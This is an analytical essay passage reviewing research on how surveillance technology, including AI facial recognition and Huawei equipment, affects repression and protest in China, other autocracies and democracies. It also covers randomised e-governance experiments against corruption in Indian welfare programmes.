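2. Add up the predicted unrest for each quarter.
3. Test whether this predicted unrest, rather than all unrest, leads to more purchases in the next quarter.

It does, and the effect grows to between 0.35 and 0.38. But the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24. That is close to the estimate from the simple comparison and is probably more reliable.

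Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. These changes suggest that police bought the software to use it, not just to impress their superiors.

Whether the software works is harder to establish, because the places that buy it are the ones where people protest. A simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead asked how strongly the same protest-friendly weather raised unrest in prefectures with more or less of the software. Measuring everything in standard deviations, they estimated

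extra unrest from protest-friendly weather = 0.92 − 0.23 × stock of police facial recognition

Such weather raised unrest by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock, and by 0.69, a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation above average. When software and cameras were measured together, the reduction was about 60 per cent. Cameras alone made no difference, presumably because people still had to watch the footage.

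The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. It also depends on the assumption that prefectures with more software did not differ in some other way that dampened protest. Beraja and colleagues checked two such possibilities. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had a much smaller effect that was indistinguishable from zero, so general enthusiasm for technology is an unlikely explanation. A prefecture's past unrest also made no difference to how the weather affected protest there.

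The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of public security AI contracts in Xinjiang, the region where digital surveillance has gone furthest.

These results come only from China, where courts and elections do not constrain the ruling party, so they cannot show how much strong constraints would change the effect. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

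They did find that unrest benefited the industry. Firms whose first government contract came from police in a prefecture with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. Police contracts can give a firm both money and access to large government datasets, and the firm can reuse what it learns from the data. Firms that began with these police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another public body in a prefecture with unrest. Local repression in China thus helped build an industry that now sells to other governments.

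### Fewer protests, and fewer clinics

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that surveillance, besides reducing protests, lets a dictator spend less on keeping people content. Without it, he usually cannot tell committed opponents from people with ordinary complaints, because both have reason to hide their views. He therefore spends on welfare and public services for everyone, which keeps most people from joining a protest. Once he can identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than this spending.

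Suppose a county has 20 people who would organise a protest, hidden among thousands who might join one. Better clinics and pensions would keep the thousands at home, at a cost of 100. Detaining a suspect costs 1. If only one in ten of the people police detain is an organiser, they have to detain 200 people to catch all 20, which costs twice as much as the clinics and pensions. If surveillance raises that rate to one in two, they need only 40 detentions, which cost less than the clinics and pensions. A government that chooses the cheaper option would then stop providing those services, including to the thousands who had never organised anything.

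To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China introduced in stages. Its first phase, which some prefectures completed by 2005, linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts, in three waves between 2008 and 2012.

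Xu compared changes in spending and arrests between places that already had a working surveillance system and places that did not. The spending data cover about 2,860 counties and districts from 1994 to 2007. The arrest data include 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners. Where the system was running, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, while spending on welfare and provision of other public goods fell.

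Both measures of repression are rough, because security budgets also pay for courts and ordinary policing, and lists of political prisoners are incomplete. Police in tense counties might have finished their systems sooner, although Xu found that past political arrests did not predict which counties joined the camera pilots, and the results held after accounting for earlier repression. Most of the technology was databases and ordinary cameras, and facial recognition arrived only in later years. If AI makes it easier to identify opponents, Xu's argument implies that the same shift should go further.

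People who can threaten unrest have some bargaining power even without elections, and Xu's findings suggest that surveillance reduces it. Researchers who measured entrenchment only by counting protests would miss this loss. They would even mistake the lack of protest for a success for citizens when wages and clinics had got worse and people were too afraid to complain.

In a 2022 talk at Rutgers, Xu reported further evidence that surveillance deters political participation. The evidence came from experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion. Xu also argued in the talk that digital surveillance can spread fast because it is unobtrusive and meets little resistance.

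### Why protest continues

Continued dissent in China suggests that surveillance is less effective than it might seem. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, points mainly to recorded dissent, which has kept rising as digital control has deepened. It also cites the 2022 protests against COVID-19 lockdowns, which grew for months despite heavy censorship and ended with open criticism of the national leadership.

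Their figures come from the China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American pro-democracy organisation Freedom House that gathers most of its data from Chinese social media. *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025) lists 1,392 events in the third quarter of 2025, 45 per cent more than a year earlier. It was the sixth quarter in a row with a year-on-year increase.

By the second quarter of 2026, the trend had reversed. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) lists 846 events, 45 per cent fewer than a year before. The organisation attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that China's internet regulator announced in February. It estimates that posts about protest on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, halved between March and June.

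Whether these counts show a rise or a fall in protest depends on how much the campaign reduced the share of protests that the Monitor's staff could find. If it halved that share, the 846 recorded events correspond to about 1,700 under the old conditions, slightly more than the roughly 1,540 recorded a year earlier (846 ÷ 0.55). If it had no effect, protest fell by nearly half. Posts and protests do not match one to one, so the true change may be anywhere in between.

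Even before the campaign, the count missed many protests. Kevin Slaten, who leads the Monitor's research and co-wrote the Oslo analysis, has said that there are many more protests than the Monitor records, Tibetan Review reported. The missing protests are probably not typical. Freedom House examined 2,970 Douyin posts about protest from the second half of 2025 and found that two-thirds had disappeared. Posts about petitioners, Beijing or Xinjiang, and violence by the authorities were deleted most often. Selective deletion could also bias *AI-tocracy*, which measures unrest through news reports. Beraja and colleagues found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, and they argue that Chinese censors generally left reports of local unrest alone in the years the paper covers, though that would be harder to argue today.

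Protests can increase even when surveillance prevents some of them, for example because the economy is getting worse. *AI-tocracy* estimates how much unrest the software prevented compared with what would have happened without it, not whether the total rose or fell. Freedom House recorded 60 per cent more protests over unpaid wages in the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year than a year earlier, and links this to slower growth. Homeowners, workers and rural residents led more than three-quarters of the protests in the second quarter of 2026. Most of these people want their wages, deposits or land, not a new government. In Xu's theory, the police would be looking for the few who might turn such complaints into a political movement, so small protests can be frequent while the ruling party remains secure.

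There are other reasons to doubt that the technology will give a ruler complete control. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that people in China comply more when they know they are being watched, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and learn what they can get away with. Carrozza and colleagues add that surveillance may reduce trust in the government and so increase the discontent it is supposed to contain. This is a plausible guess, but they do not measure this effect directly, and it is hard to reconcile with Xu's view that digital surveillance provokes little resistance.

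A more basic limit is that people hide their views under repression, and software that predicts what they think has to learn from what they say and do. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang tested it with Chinese censorship data and found that a program became worse at spotting posts to censor when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Its accuracy fell most in a crisis, when people suddenly said what they thought. Data from freer societies improved its accuracy, while more data of the same kind did little to help.

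This dilemma affects language models that read posts for signs of discontent far more than cameras that identify people at demonstrations, because people can hide their opinions more easily than their faces. Xu, too, accepts that repression could make citizens hide their views, but thinks that governments can limit this by keeping most arrests out of sight.

China's system also relies on many people, because a camera can match a face to a name but someone still has to visit that person. Carrozza and colleagues describe neighbourhood committees, local officials, community police stations and informants that were part of everyday life long before the software. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, also describe a system that combines digital technology with grassroots organisations.

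Carrozza and colleagues nevertheless expect AI to do the most harm in semi-democratic countries that lack such a network of informants and local officials, because a government there can now buy a system it could never have built. This fits the low-capacity ruler who uses AI to make up for a weak police force. But it is hard to reconcile with their point that informants and local officials make China's cameras effective, since a government without them may get much less for its money. The Chinese evidence also suggests that staff matter, since cameras did nothing without software, and police changed whom they hired once they had both. Studies of what happened after Huawei installed the equipment abroad could test whether it works without the people.

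## The effect of the same equipment in autocracies and democracies

Huawei, the world's largest supplier of telecommunications equipment, is a Chinese firm that has sold to both dictatorships and democracies, and in some countries it also sent engineers to help run the equipment. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter (2025) asked whether this equipment led to more digital repression under some institutions than under others. Digital repression is the use of online monitoring, filtering, internet shutdowns and arrests for online speech against political opponents. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether institutions change how a technology affects political power, although most of the equipment was not AI.

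The sales data come from AidData, an American research group that tracks Chinese development finance. They cover 153 Huawei projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Populous and poor countries were more likely to receive these projects, as were countries that already received Chinese aid. After accounting for such differences, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive them. Chinese surveillance AI, by contrast, goes disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies.

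Carter and Carter give two reasons to expect the equipment to do more harm in autocracies. An autocrat who fears mass protest has a motive to use it against organisers, while an elected government has more to gain from cheap broadband. If an elected government does want to spy on its critics, a court, legislature or newspaper may stop it. Their main results cannot separate the two reasons, so a lack of harm in democracies would not by itself show that constraints had prevented it.

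### A comparison for each recipient

The study measures repression with four V-Dem scores. Experts judge how often a government blocks political content online, how often it shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors political content on social media, and how likely it is to arrest someone for a political post. Higher scores mean more repression. V-Dem's Polyarchy index measures electoral democracy from 0 to 1. The study counts countries below 0.42 as autocracies and all others as democracies, so the democracies include both weak and mature ones.

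A simple comparison of recipients with other countries would mislead, because recipients were poorer and larger to begin with. Carter and Carter used a method called generalized synthetic control, which builds a separate comparison for each recipient:

1. Take the countries of the same regime type that never received a Huawei transfer, and find the patterns that their repression scores share over time. (The version used here also draws on the recipients' own scores from before their transfers.)
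2. For each recipient, use at least five years before the transfer to work out how closely its score followed each pattern.
3. Continue that mixture of patterns past the date of the transfer, to project what the score would have been without it.
4. Subtract the projection from the actual score in each later year, and average the results over years and countries.

Suppose the other countries' scores follow two patterns, one flat and one rising by 0.2 a year. A recipient whose score was rising by 0.1 a year before the transfer matches an equal mixture of the two. If the rising pattern climbs by 0.6 after the transfer, the recipient's projected rise is half of that, or 0.3. If its score rises by 0.7 instead, the estimated effect of the transfer is the remaining 0.4.

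The calculation also allows for income, electricity supply, coups, presidential elections, and recorded protests and repression. When Carter and Carter hid some of the years just before each transfer and projected the scores for those years, the projections matched the real scores well. This supports the method but cannot rule out a coincidence of timing. If a new president orders a network from Huawei and a crackdown on bloggers in the same year, the method counts the crackdown as an effect of the network.

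### How large the effects are

The table gives the estimates for transfers of at least $1 million, which 34 countries received. Standard errors are in brackets. The last two columns, which Carter and Carter did not publish, are calculated from their figures.

| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies | Difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) | 0.322 | 3.0 |
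| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) | 0.558 | 3.3 |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) | 0.192 | 0.9 |
| Arrests for online content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) | 0.387 | 2.0 |

All four kinds of repression increased in autocracies. V-Dem's scores have no natural unit, so Carter and Carter compare the increases with the average gap between autocracies and democracies. The average filtering score is 0.94 in autocracies, close to Uganda's in 2021, and −1.28 in democracies, close to Canada's or Germany's. The gap is therefore 2.22, and the 0.399 increase in filtering is 18 per cent of it. Carter and Carter put the effects on filtering, shutdowns and monitoring at 20 to 25 per cent of the gap, and the effect on arrests at about 10 per cent. Their range is slightly higher than the 18 per cent calculated here for filtering.

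These are moderate effects on governments that were already repressive. They took a year or two to appear and then mostly held steady or grew. Ten years after a transfer, the increase in shutdowns was about 35 per cent of the gap.

### Whether the two groups really differ

Carter and Carter report "no clear or consistent effect" for democracies. But they tested whether each group's effect differed from zero, not whether the two groups' effects differed from each other. A significant effect in only one group does not establish that the effects differ, because the other estimate may simply be too imprecise to reach significance.

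The z column tests the difference itself. It divides the difference by its own standard error, and treats the two estimates as independent, which is reasonable for separate groups of countries. For filtering,

z = (0.399 − 0.077) ÷ √(0.093² + 0.052²) = 3.0

If the groups did not differ, a value above 1.96 would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. The values for filtering and shutdowns are well above 1.96, the value for arrests is barely above it, and the value for social media monitoring is far below it. The estimate for democracies is about half the one for autocracies, but both are so imprecise that the true difference could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6.

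Monitoring is the outcome closest to surveillance AI, since software that scans millions of posts for dissent does the kind of monitoring this score measures. The evidence that institutions matter is therefore weakest for monitoring, the outcome most useful for forecasting AI's effects, and strongest for shutdowns, which don't require AI.

The result also depends on the size threshold for transfers. For shutdowns, the difference between autocracies and democracies passes the test at all five thresholds in the study, from $250,000 to $10 million. For filtering, it passes only at $1 million and above, and for arrests, only at $1 million. At the $250,000 threshold, filtering increased significantly in democracies too.

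The difference between autocracies and democracies depends even more on which countries count as democracies. In an online appendix, Carter and Carter (2024) repeated the analysis with other cut-offs on the Polyarchy index, with Polity, and with a yes-or-no classification by the political scientists Boix, Miller and Rosato. They describe the results as substantively unchanged, which is fair for most of the autocracies' estimates, but the differences between the two groups change a good deal. The table below gives z for each difference, again calculated from the published figures for transfers of at least $1 million. A negative value means that the democracies had the larger estimate.

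| Democracies are countries with | Filtering | Shutdowns | Monitoring | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyarchy of at least 0.42 (main analysis) | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Polyarchy of at least 0.33 | 1.1 | 2.0 | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| Polyarchy of at least 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Polyarchy of at least 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Polity above 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Free elections and a broad vote (Boix and others) | 0.3 | 2.0 | −0.7 | 0.9 |

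The effects on filtering, shutdowns and arrests are larger in autocracies under every classification, so the direction of the difference is probably right. The difference is significant in most rows only for shutdowns. For monitoring, the estimate is larger in democracies under three of the five alternative classifications.

Lowering the cut-off from 0.42 to 0.33 reclassifies a narrow band of autocracies as democracies and nearly doubles the estimated effect on monitoring in democracies, from 0.203 to 0.394. The comparison countries also change, so the reclassified countries may not explain the whole increase. Still, the increase suggests that governments with real but flawed elections used the equipment, and that the result depends largely on where the cut-off divides them.

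These results don't show that the equipment restrains rulers where institutions are strong. In the main analysis, shutdowns and arrests fell slightly in democracies, but neither fall is distinguishable from zero. With a more conventional method, which compares changes before and after the transfers, both falls are significant. That method also shows no significant effect on monitoring in autocracies (0.041, standard error 0.064), which is another reason not to treat the monitoring result as evidence either way.

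### Courts, civic groups and the press

A two-way split hides the differences among democracies, so Carter and Carter also tested whether five separate constraints changed the effect within that group. The five were freedom for parties and civic groups to organise, the rule of law, legislative oversight, free elections, and journalists' freedom from harassment. The first, the second and the last seemed to offer the most protection. For social media monitoring and the rule of law, which V-Dem scores from 0 to 1, the estimate is

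effect of a transfer = 1.426 − 1.780 × rule of law

A transfer raises monitoring by 0.54 in a democracy that scores 0.5, has no effect at a score of 0.80, and lowers monitoring by 0.18 at 0.9. Legislative oversight made a smaller difference, mainly to shutdowns and monitoring, and free elections made little difference to either. If that is right, courts and reporters who can act between elections protect people from surveillance more than the power to vote a government out does.

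Carter and Carter call their findings on democracies preliminary, and three limitations support that description. Countries with good courts also tend to have a free press and active civic groups, and the tests examined one constraint at a time, so they cannot separate the effect of one from the effects of the others. V-Dem's experts supply both the constraint scores and the repression scores, so an expert who thinks badly of a government may mark it down on both. The constraints were also measured during the years when the equipment was in use, with some allowance for earlier values, so the results would be misleading if the equipment weakened a constraint.

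Synthetic control cannot handle this kind of interaction, so the tests used the more conventional method, which found almost no effect on monitoring in autocracies. Taken literally, the resulting equation has the odd implication that Huawei's equipment increases monitoring far more in a democracy with weak courts than in a dictatorship. That could be true, since many dictatorships already monitored heavily before Huawei arrived, and an elected government with few checks may have had more room to increase monitoring. The result could also arise because a straight line fits the data badly.

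### Uganda, Zambia and Costa Rica

Three of the countries that Carter and Carter describe show how the equipment and the constraints can meet in practice.

In 2015 the government of Uganda's long-serving president, Yoweri Museveni, received a "safe city" system with 20 cameras at ten points in the capital, Kampala. By 2018 the security services were tracking Bobi Wine, a musician and Museveni's leading opponent. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that police put spyware on Wine's phone and asked Huawei engineers in the same office to help run it. The engineers helped them intercept his encrypted messages and follow his movements. Uganda's constitution guarantees a right to privacy, but no institution enforced it against the government, and new laws in 2010, 2011 and 2022 widened the state's powers over private messages and online speech. In 2019 the government bought a much larger Huawei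 camera system with facial recognition for $126 million.

Uganda's experience also helps show whether imported equipment works in a state without China's network of officials and informants. The police had the equipment and a target but could not carry out the interception without help from the supplier's staff. A ruler can import skilled people along with the machines, at least to follow a few prominent opponents, but watching a whole population would take many more of them. Shutdowns need the fewest people, which may be one reason they increased so clearly.

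Zambia's government was elected, but under President Edward Lungu its security forces still used Huawei technology, with help from Huawei employees, to intercept journalists' messages and to locate and arrest the journalists. The equipment did much the same in Uganda. The two cases differed later, when Lungu lost the 2021 election and left office despite the spying. The study could not capture this difference because its outcomes measure repression, not whether rulers stay in power. Carter and Carter leave that question to later research.

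Costa Rica is the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei transfers in the data and one of Latin America's strongest democracies. In 2018 its new president, Carlos Alvarado, quietly set up a unit that collected confidential personal data from other public bodies. He later said the purpose was to design better policy. In 2020 prosecutors raided the presidential offices. Senior officials resigned, the legislature held hearings, and Alvarado closed the unit.

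In Costa Rica, other institutions did make the government give way, but nothing in the account connects the unit to Huawei. The unit used records that the state already held, which any government with a database could have done. The case shows that Costa Rica's constraints work, but it suggests only by analogy that they would stop an abuse of imported equipment. The institutions also took about two years to act.

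### Experts, secrets and telephone networks

An expert who reads that Huawei has built a country's network may assume that the government is now spying more, and score it accordingly. Carter and Carter checked for this by testing whether other Chinese involvement (development aid, weapons and official finance) also raised the repression scores, as it would if experts were reacting to China's presence. They report no evidence of an effect, but their figures are less clear. Of 24 estimates, five are positive and significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about one, and three of the five concern social media monitoring. In autocracies, a large amount of official finance was associated with an increase of 0.309 in the monitoring score and 0.186 in the arrests score, not far below the estimates for Huawei.

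Some of that finance may have paid for Huawei equipment, so this result doesn't prove that the experts were biased. But it is harder to attribute the increase in monitoring and arrests to the equipment rather than to a wider relationship with China. This problem applies less to the finding on filtering, because no form of Chinese finance significantly increased filtering.

A second check replaced V-Dem's scores with Freedom House's ratings of internet freedom. In autocracies, the total rating fell by 3 to 4 points out of 100 after a transfer, which is consistent with the main result. In democracies, it rose by 1.8 points for transfers of at least $500,000 but fell by 3.2 points when the threshold was $250,000. This check provides little evidence about democracies because adding a few small deals changes the sign of the result.

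Huawei's contracts are often secret, so the comparison group probably includes countries that also had its equipment. Carter and Carter argue that this makes their estimates a lower bound, because repression in these hidden recipients raises the projections. The argument holds if the hidden deals were similar to the known ones. But if deals are more likely to become known after reporters catch a government misusing the equipment, the known deals overrepresent the worst cases and the estimates are too high.

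The equipment is the largest obstacle to applying these results to AI. Communications projects account for about 90 per cent of the money and energy projects for most of the rest. The largest item was a $300 million credit for Indonesia's state-owned telephone company. The median recipient got $1.2 million, enough for a modest surveillance system or part of a rural network. The data do not show what each contract contained, so the study uses the contract's value as a stand-in.

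Such equipment could plausibly aid repression, especially filtering. Huawei's networks generally include devices that inspect internet traffic and can block some of it. Researchers have found these devices in 72 countries, and governments have used them for censorship in at least 18. The spread of the internet does not seem to explain the results, since Carter and Carter found that greater internet and telephone use had no detectable effect on repression. But they did not run the same test on Ericsson or Nokia networks, so the study cannot show whether a government would have done less harm with European equipment.

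### A more sceptical reading of Africa

*The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone, 2020) argued that Chinese money had not made African governments more authoritarian, and that critics had overstated China's role. Ethiopia received almost half of the $6.8 billion that China lent for communications in Africa between 2000 and 2016. Yet under Abiy Ahmed, who became prime minister in 2018, it freed its press and began to open its telephone market to foreign firms.

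Ethiopia's earlier spying relied on many suppliers. American intelligence began training Ethiopian agents to intercept communications in 2002, and the government later bought spyware from an Italian company and from one based first in Britain and then in Germany. Gagliardone imagines an American-trained Ethiopian spy using European software to collect data from a Chinese network. In his view, the government's own politics determined how it used this training and technology. Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, similarly describes Chinese products as part of a worldwide market for intrusive tools.

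Gagliardone and the statistical study both find that China supplies governments of every kind, and Gagliardone accepts that abuses are more likely in authoritarian states. But they differ on whether the equipment adds anything to what a government would have done without it. Ethiopia's opening under Abiy cannot settle that, because a new leader can loosen controls that the equipment had tightened, and nobody knows how Ethiopia would have developed with a different network. The example is also weaker now, because the government cut off telephones and internet in the Tigray region when war broke out there in November 2020.

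His doubts about whether the systems work are harder to dismiss. Huawei promised a 15 per cent fall in violent crime in Islamabad. Crime fell in 2016, but it had risen by 33 per cent by the end of 2018. In Nairobi and Mombasa the cameras made no visible difference to crime. Gagliardone concludes that the success of such systems in China depends on bureaucracies and policies that are not exported with the cameras. But preventing crime by strangers across a whole city is much harder than following one politician whose face and phone number the police already have, so a system that fails to reduce crime can still be dangerous.

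### African cameras in 2026

Since 2017, the last year in the Huawei data, African governments have bought far more equipment that does use AI. A March 2026 report by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, covers "smart city" surveillance in 11 countries: Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. These countries have spent at least $2 billion on systems that recognise faces and number plates, mostly from Chinese companies, according to the institute's announcement (Inter Press Service, *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa*, 2026). That is more than the value of all the Huawei projects in the earlier worldwide data. The true figure is higher, because the researchers found no spending figures for two of the countries and only incomplete ones for the other nine.

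The spending does not follow regime type in any simple way. Nigeria spent the most, over $470 million, followed by Mauritius with $456 million and Kenya with $219 million. Mauritius has about 1.3 million people, so it spent roughly $350 per person, while Nigeria spent about $2. In an earlier study of five countries, the Institute of Development Studies found that Ghana, long one of Africa's stronger democracies, and Morocco, a monarchy, had each spent over $250 million.

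The report found no convincing evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. In Mozambique, it found cameras in places where the political opposition was concentrated, and in Zimbabwe, critics of the government feared that facial recognition was aimed at them. These findings are cause for alarm, but they don't establish how much harm the systems did. Opposition parties often do best in cities, where any police force would put its cameras first. Fear of being watched can keep people at home whether or not the cameras work, but the announcement gives no figures for how many stayed away.

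The report also cannot show how much institutions matter. All 11 governments bought the systems, so there is no comparison group, and the researchers found inadequate legal safeguards across the countries they studied. A study that applied synthetic control to these purchases, using the date and contents of each contract, would come much closer to answering the question for AI.

Constraints can stop one system and fail to stop another in the same country, as happened in Mauritius. *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius* (Kasenally, 2022) describes a proposal to route the country's social media traffic through government-controlled servers. Local and international civic groups campaigned against it, and observers believe they did much to get it shelved. The same groups had far less effect on Huawei's Safe City cameras, which Kasenally says arrived through an opaque and irregular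 process. Campaigners could read the social media plan and criticize it in detail, but the camera contract required the police and the national telephone company to cite confidentiality when civic groups asked about it.

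## Digital monitoring of officials

Governments also use technology to monitor their own employees. E-governance systems, which run public payments, records, taxes, procurement and services digitally, log who claimed what and when. Economists have tested several of these systems by randomly choosing which districts or offices got them first, so their results are easier to trust than comparisons of countries that chose to buy cameras or networks.

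### From record to punishment

Monitoring restrains an official only if four things happen:

1. A system records what the official does. This step fails if the abuse leaves no trace, as with a cash bribe, or if the official enters the data himself and lies.
2. Someone sees the record. This fails if nobody reads it, or if it arrives too late to check.
3. That person wants to act. This fails if he takes a share of the stolen money or doesn't much care.
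4. That person can act. This fails if he has no power to punish, or if a politician protects the official.

The chance of punishment is found by multiplying the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps worked. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a clerk can steal 10 and would lose 50 if punished. A new digital system raises the chance that the theft leaves a record from 0.2 to 0.9. The chance that someone sees the record is 0.8, and the chance that this person wants to act is also 0.8. The chance that the boss can then punish the clerk is 0.8 in one office but 0.1 in another, where a local politician usually prevents it.

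| | Chance of punishment before | Chance of punishment after | Expected penalty after | Does theft still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boss can punish** | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 10% | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 46% | 23 | No |
| **Politician protects the clerk** | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 1% | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 6% | 3 | Yes |

Theft was profitable in both offices before the system was introduced, but only in the second afterwards. The technology works equally well in both, so the difference comes entirely from a step it doesn't affect, which makes this a small-scale example of an interaction effect.

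### Paying village councils in Bihar

India's rural employment guarantee, the largest programme of its kind in the world, entitles every rural household to 100 days of paid manual work a year. The federal government pays for it and village councils run it. The programme has suffered badly from leakage, meaning money recorded as spent that never reaches its intended recipients. Officials invent "ghost workers" or claim wages for real villagers who did no work. In parts of Bihar, one of India's poorest states, the number of households that told surveyors they had worked was only 59 per cent of the number on the official list.

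In *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020) tested a new way of paying the councils. The experiment covered 195 subdistricts with 33 million people. A lottery gave 69 subdistricts the new system from September 2012 to March 2013, while the other 126 kept the old one.

Under the old system, each council received an advance. When the money ran out, the council asked for more, certifying that it had spent the last instalment but not naming the workers. Subdistrict and district officials had to approve the request, and refilling an account took three months on average. Councils entered the workers' names later, and after six months a typical council had entered the details for only about 60 per cent of its spending. By the time an auditor asked, a supposed worker might have moved away or forgotten the job.

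The new "just-in-time" system ended wage advances. A village official had to enter each worker's details before the state's account automatically transferred the wages owed. An auditor could take a fresh list of names to the village and ask those people whether they had worked and been paid.

The new system was not certain to reduce theft. Higher-level officials, who used to demand a share of what village officials stole, could no longer hold up the money. A village official who no longer had to share might have stolen more.

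Spending fell by 24 per cent under the new system, but villagers do not seem to have lost work. In a survey of 9,670 households, the share reporting work was about 3 per cent in the comparison areas and 0.9 points higher under the new system, though this difference could be due to chance. The official database recorded 13 per cent fewer days of work, while the survey ruled out a fall of even 1 per cent, so most of the missing days had probably never been worked.

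Two other pieces of evidence fit this reading. Banerjee and colleagues matched the programme's list of workers against a census of 34 million people, and found about 5 per cent fewer unmatched names under the new system. Officials also had to declare their wealth, and the median value of their cash, savings, jewellery and vehicles was about 10 per cent lower in areas with the new system. Both measures are rough, since names can fail to match because of spelling and corrupt officials may lie about their savings.

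Every 100 audits led to 94 formal demands for an explanation, but only about three complaints to the police and one or two dismissals. Even so, in the three months after the experiment, audits found irregularities twice as often in areas that had used the new system (10 per cent of audits against 5). Less money seems to have leaked in those areas, so auditors were probably catching a larger share of the cheating.

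The new system made workers wait another 46 days for their wages, on top of the roughly 70 days they already waited in the first months of the experiment. Most village officials lacked the equipment or training to enter the data themselves, so they had to travel to the subdistrict office, and they put off the trip. The bank also let small payment requests pile up before processing them.

These delays helped to end the reform. Officials who had lost income lobbied against it, and the only figures available showed lower spending and slower payment. They could argue that the new rules were destroying the programme, because nobody had yet analysed the household survey that suggested otherwise. Villagers had gained little and had no reason to defend the system. The state cancelled the reform in April 2013, after seven months.

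The federal government had a better reason to continue the reform because it had been paying the ghost workers' wages. It was already encouraging other states to adopt a similar system that paid workers' bank accounts directly, and in 2015 its rural development ministry cited the Bihar results to argue for extending this system nationwide. Banerjee and colleagues compared districts that adopted it earlier and later. Wage spending fell by 19 per cent in the year of adoption and stayed lower. The estimated fall was 14 per cent when they allowed for each district's own trend. After several years, officials had apparently not found a way around the system. But the researchers did not survey households this time, so the claim that the savings came from less theft rather than less work for labourers rests on the evidence from Bihar.

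(One of the five researchers, Santhosh Mathew, was the head of Bihar's rural development department at the time and helped to design the reform. The lottery and the independent survey limit how much this could have influenced the results.)

### Fingerprints in Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand

In the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, supervisors of the same work programme often controlled the workers' post office accounts. A supervisor might report that a worker who had earned 100 rupees was owed 150, pay her 90 and keep the other 60. In 2010 the state began to extend a system meant to stop this. Workers and pensioners gave their fingerprints and received a "smartcard" linked to a new bank account. To collect her money, a worker put the card into a device in her village and scanned a finger that the device chose at random. If the fingerprint matched, the device printed a receipt.

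Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts with 19 million people received the system. After two years, only about half the payments in the first group used it. Still, households' earnings from the work programme rose by 24 per cent while government spending stayed the same. They estimated that leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41 per cent. In the pension programme it fell by 2.8 points, or 47 per cent. Workers also received their wages six to ten days sooner.

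The system introduced new paying agents, usually local women, as well as fingerprint checks. In the villages that switched, payments sped up for everyone, but leakage fell only among people who had cards. This suggests that the fingerprint checks reduced theft and the new agents reduced delay. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the lottery did not decide who got a card within a village.

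The savings from lower leakage went to workers in Andhra Pradesh and to the treasury in Bihar, which probably affected how long each reform lasted. Local officials in Andhra Pradesh also complained to their superiors, passing on many more bad stories about smartcards than good ones. The government nearly scrapped the project in 2013. It kept the project partly because of the experiment's results and partly because about nine in ten users preferred the new system.

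The government also let people without cards, or whose fingerprints didn't work, collect their money by the old manual method. Muralidharan and colleagues first saw this as a loophole, and it probably did let some payments to ghost recipients continue. They later concluded that it had kept genuine recipients from losing their income.

Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, was stricter. It required households collecting subsidised food to provide proof of identity linked to Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) found in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* that corruption fell, but that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

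Even the fall in corruption is contested. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and others argued that public summaries of the study gave a false impression, because the experiment did not show that leakage fell after the fingerprint checks began. The published study also uses natural experiments, so its finding on corruption may still be sound, but if they are right, that finding does not rest on random assignment.

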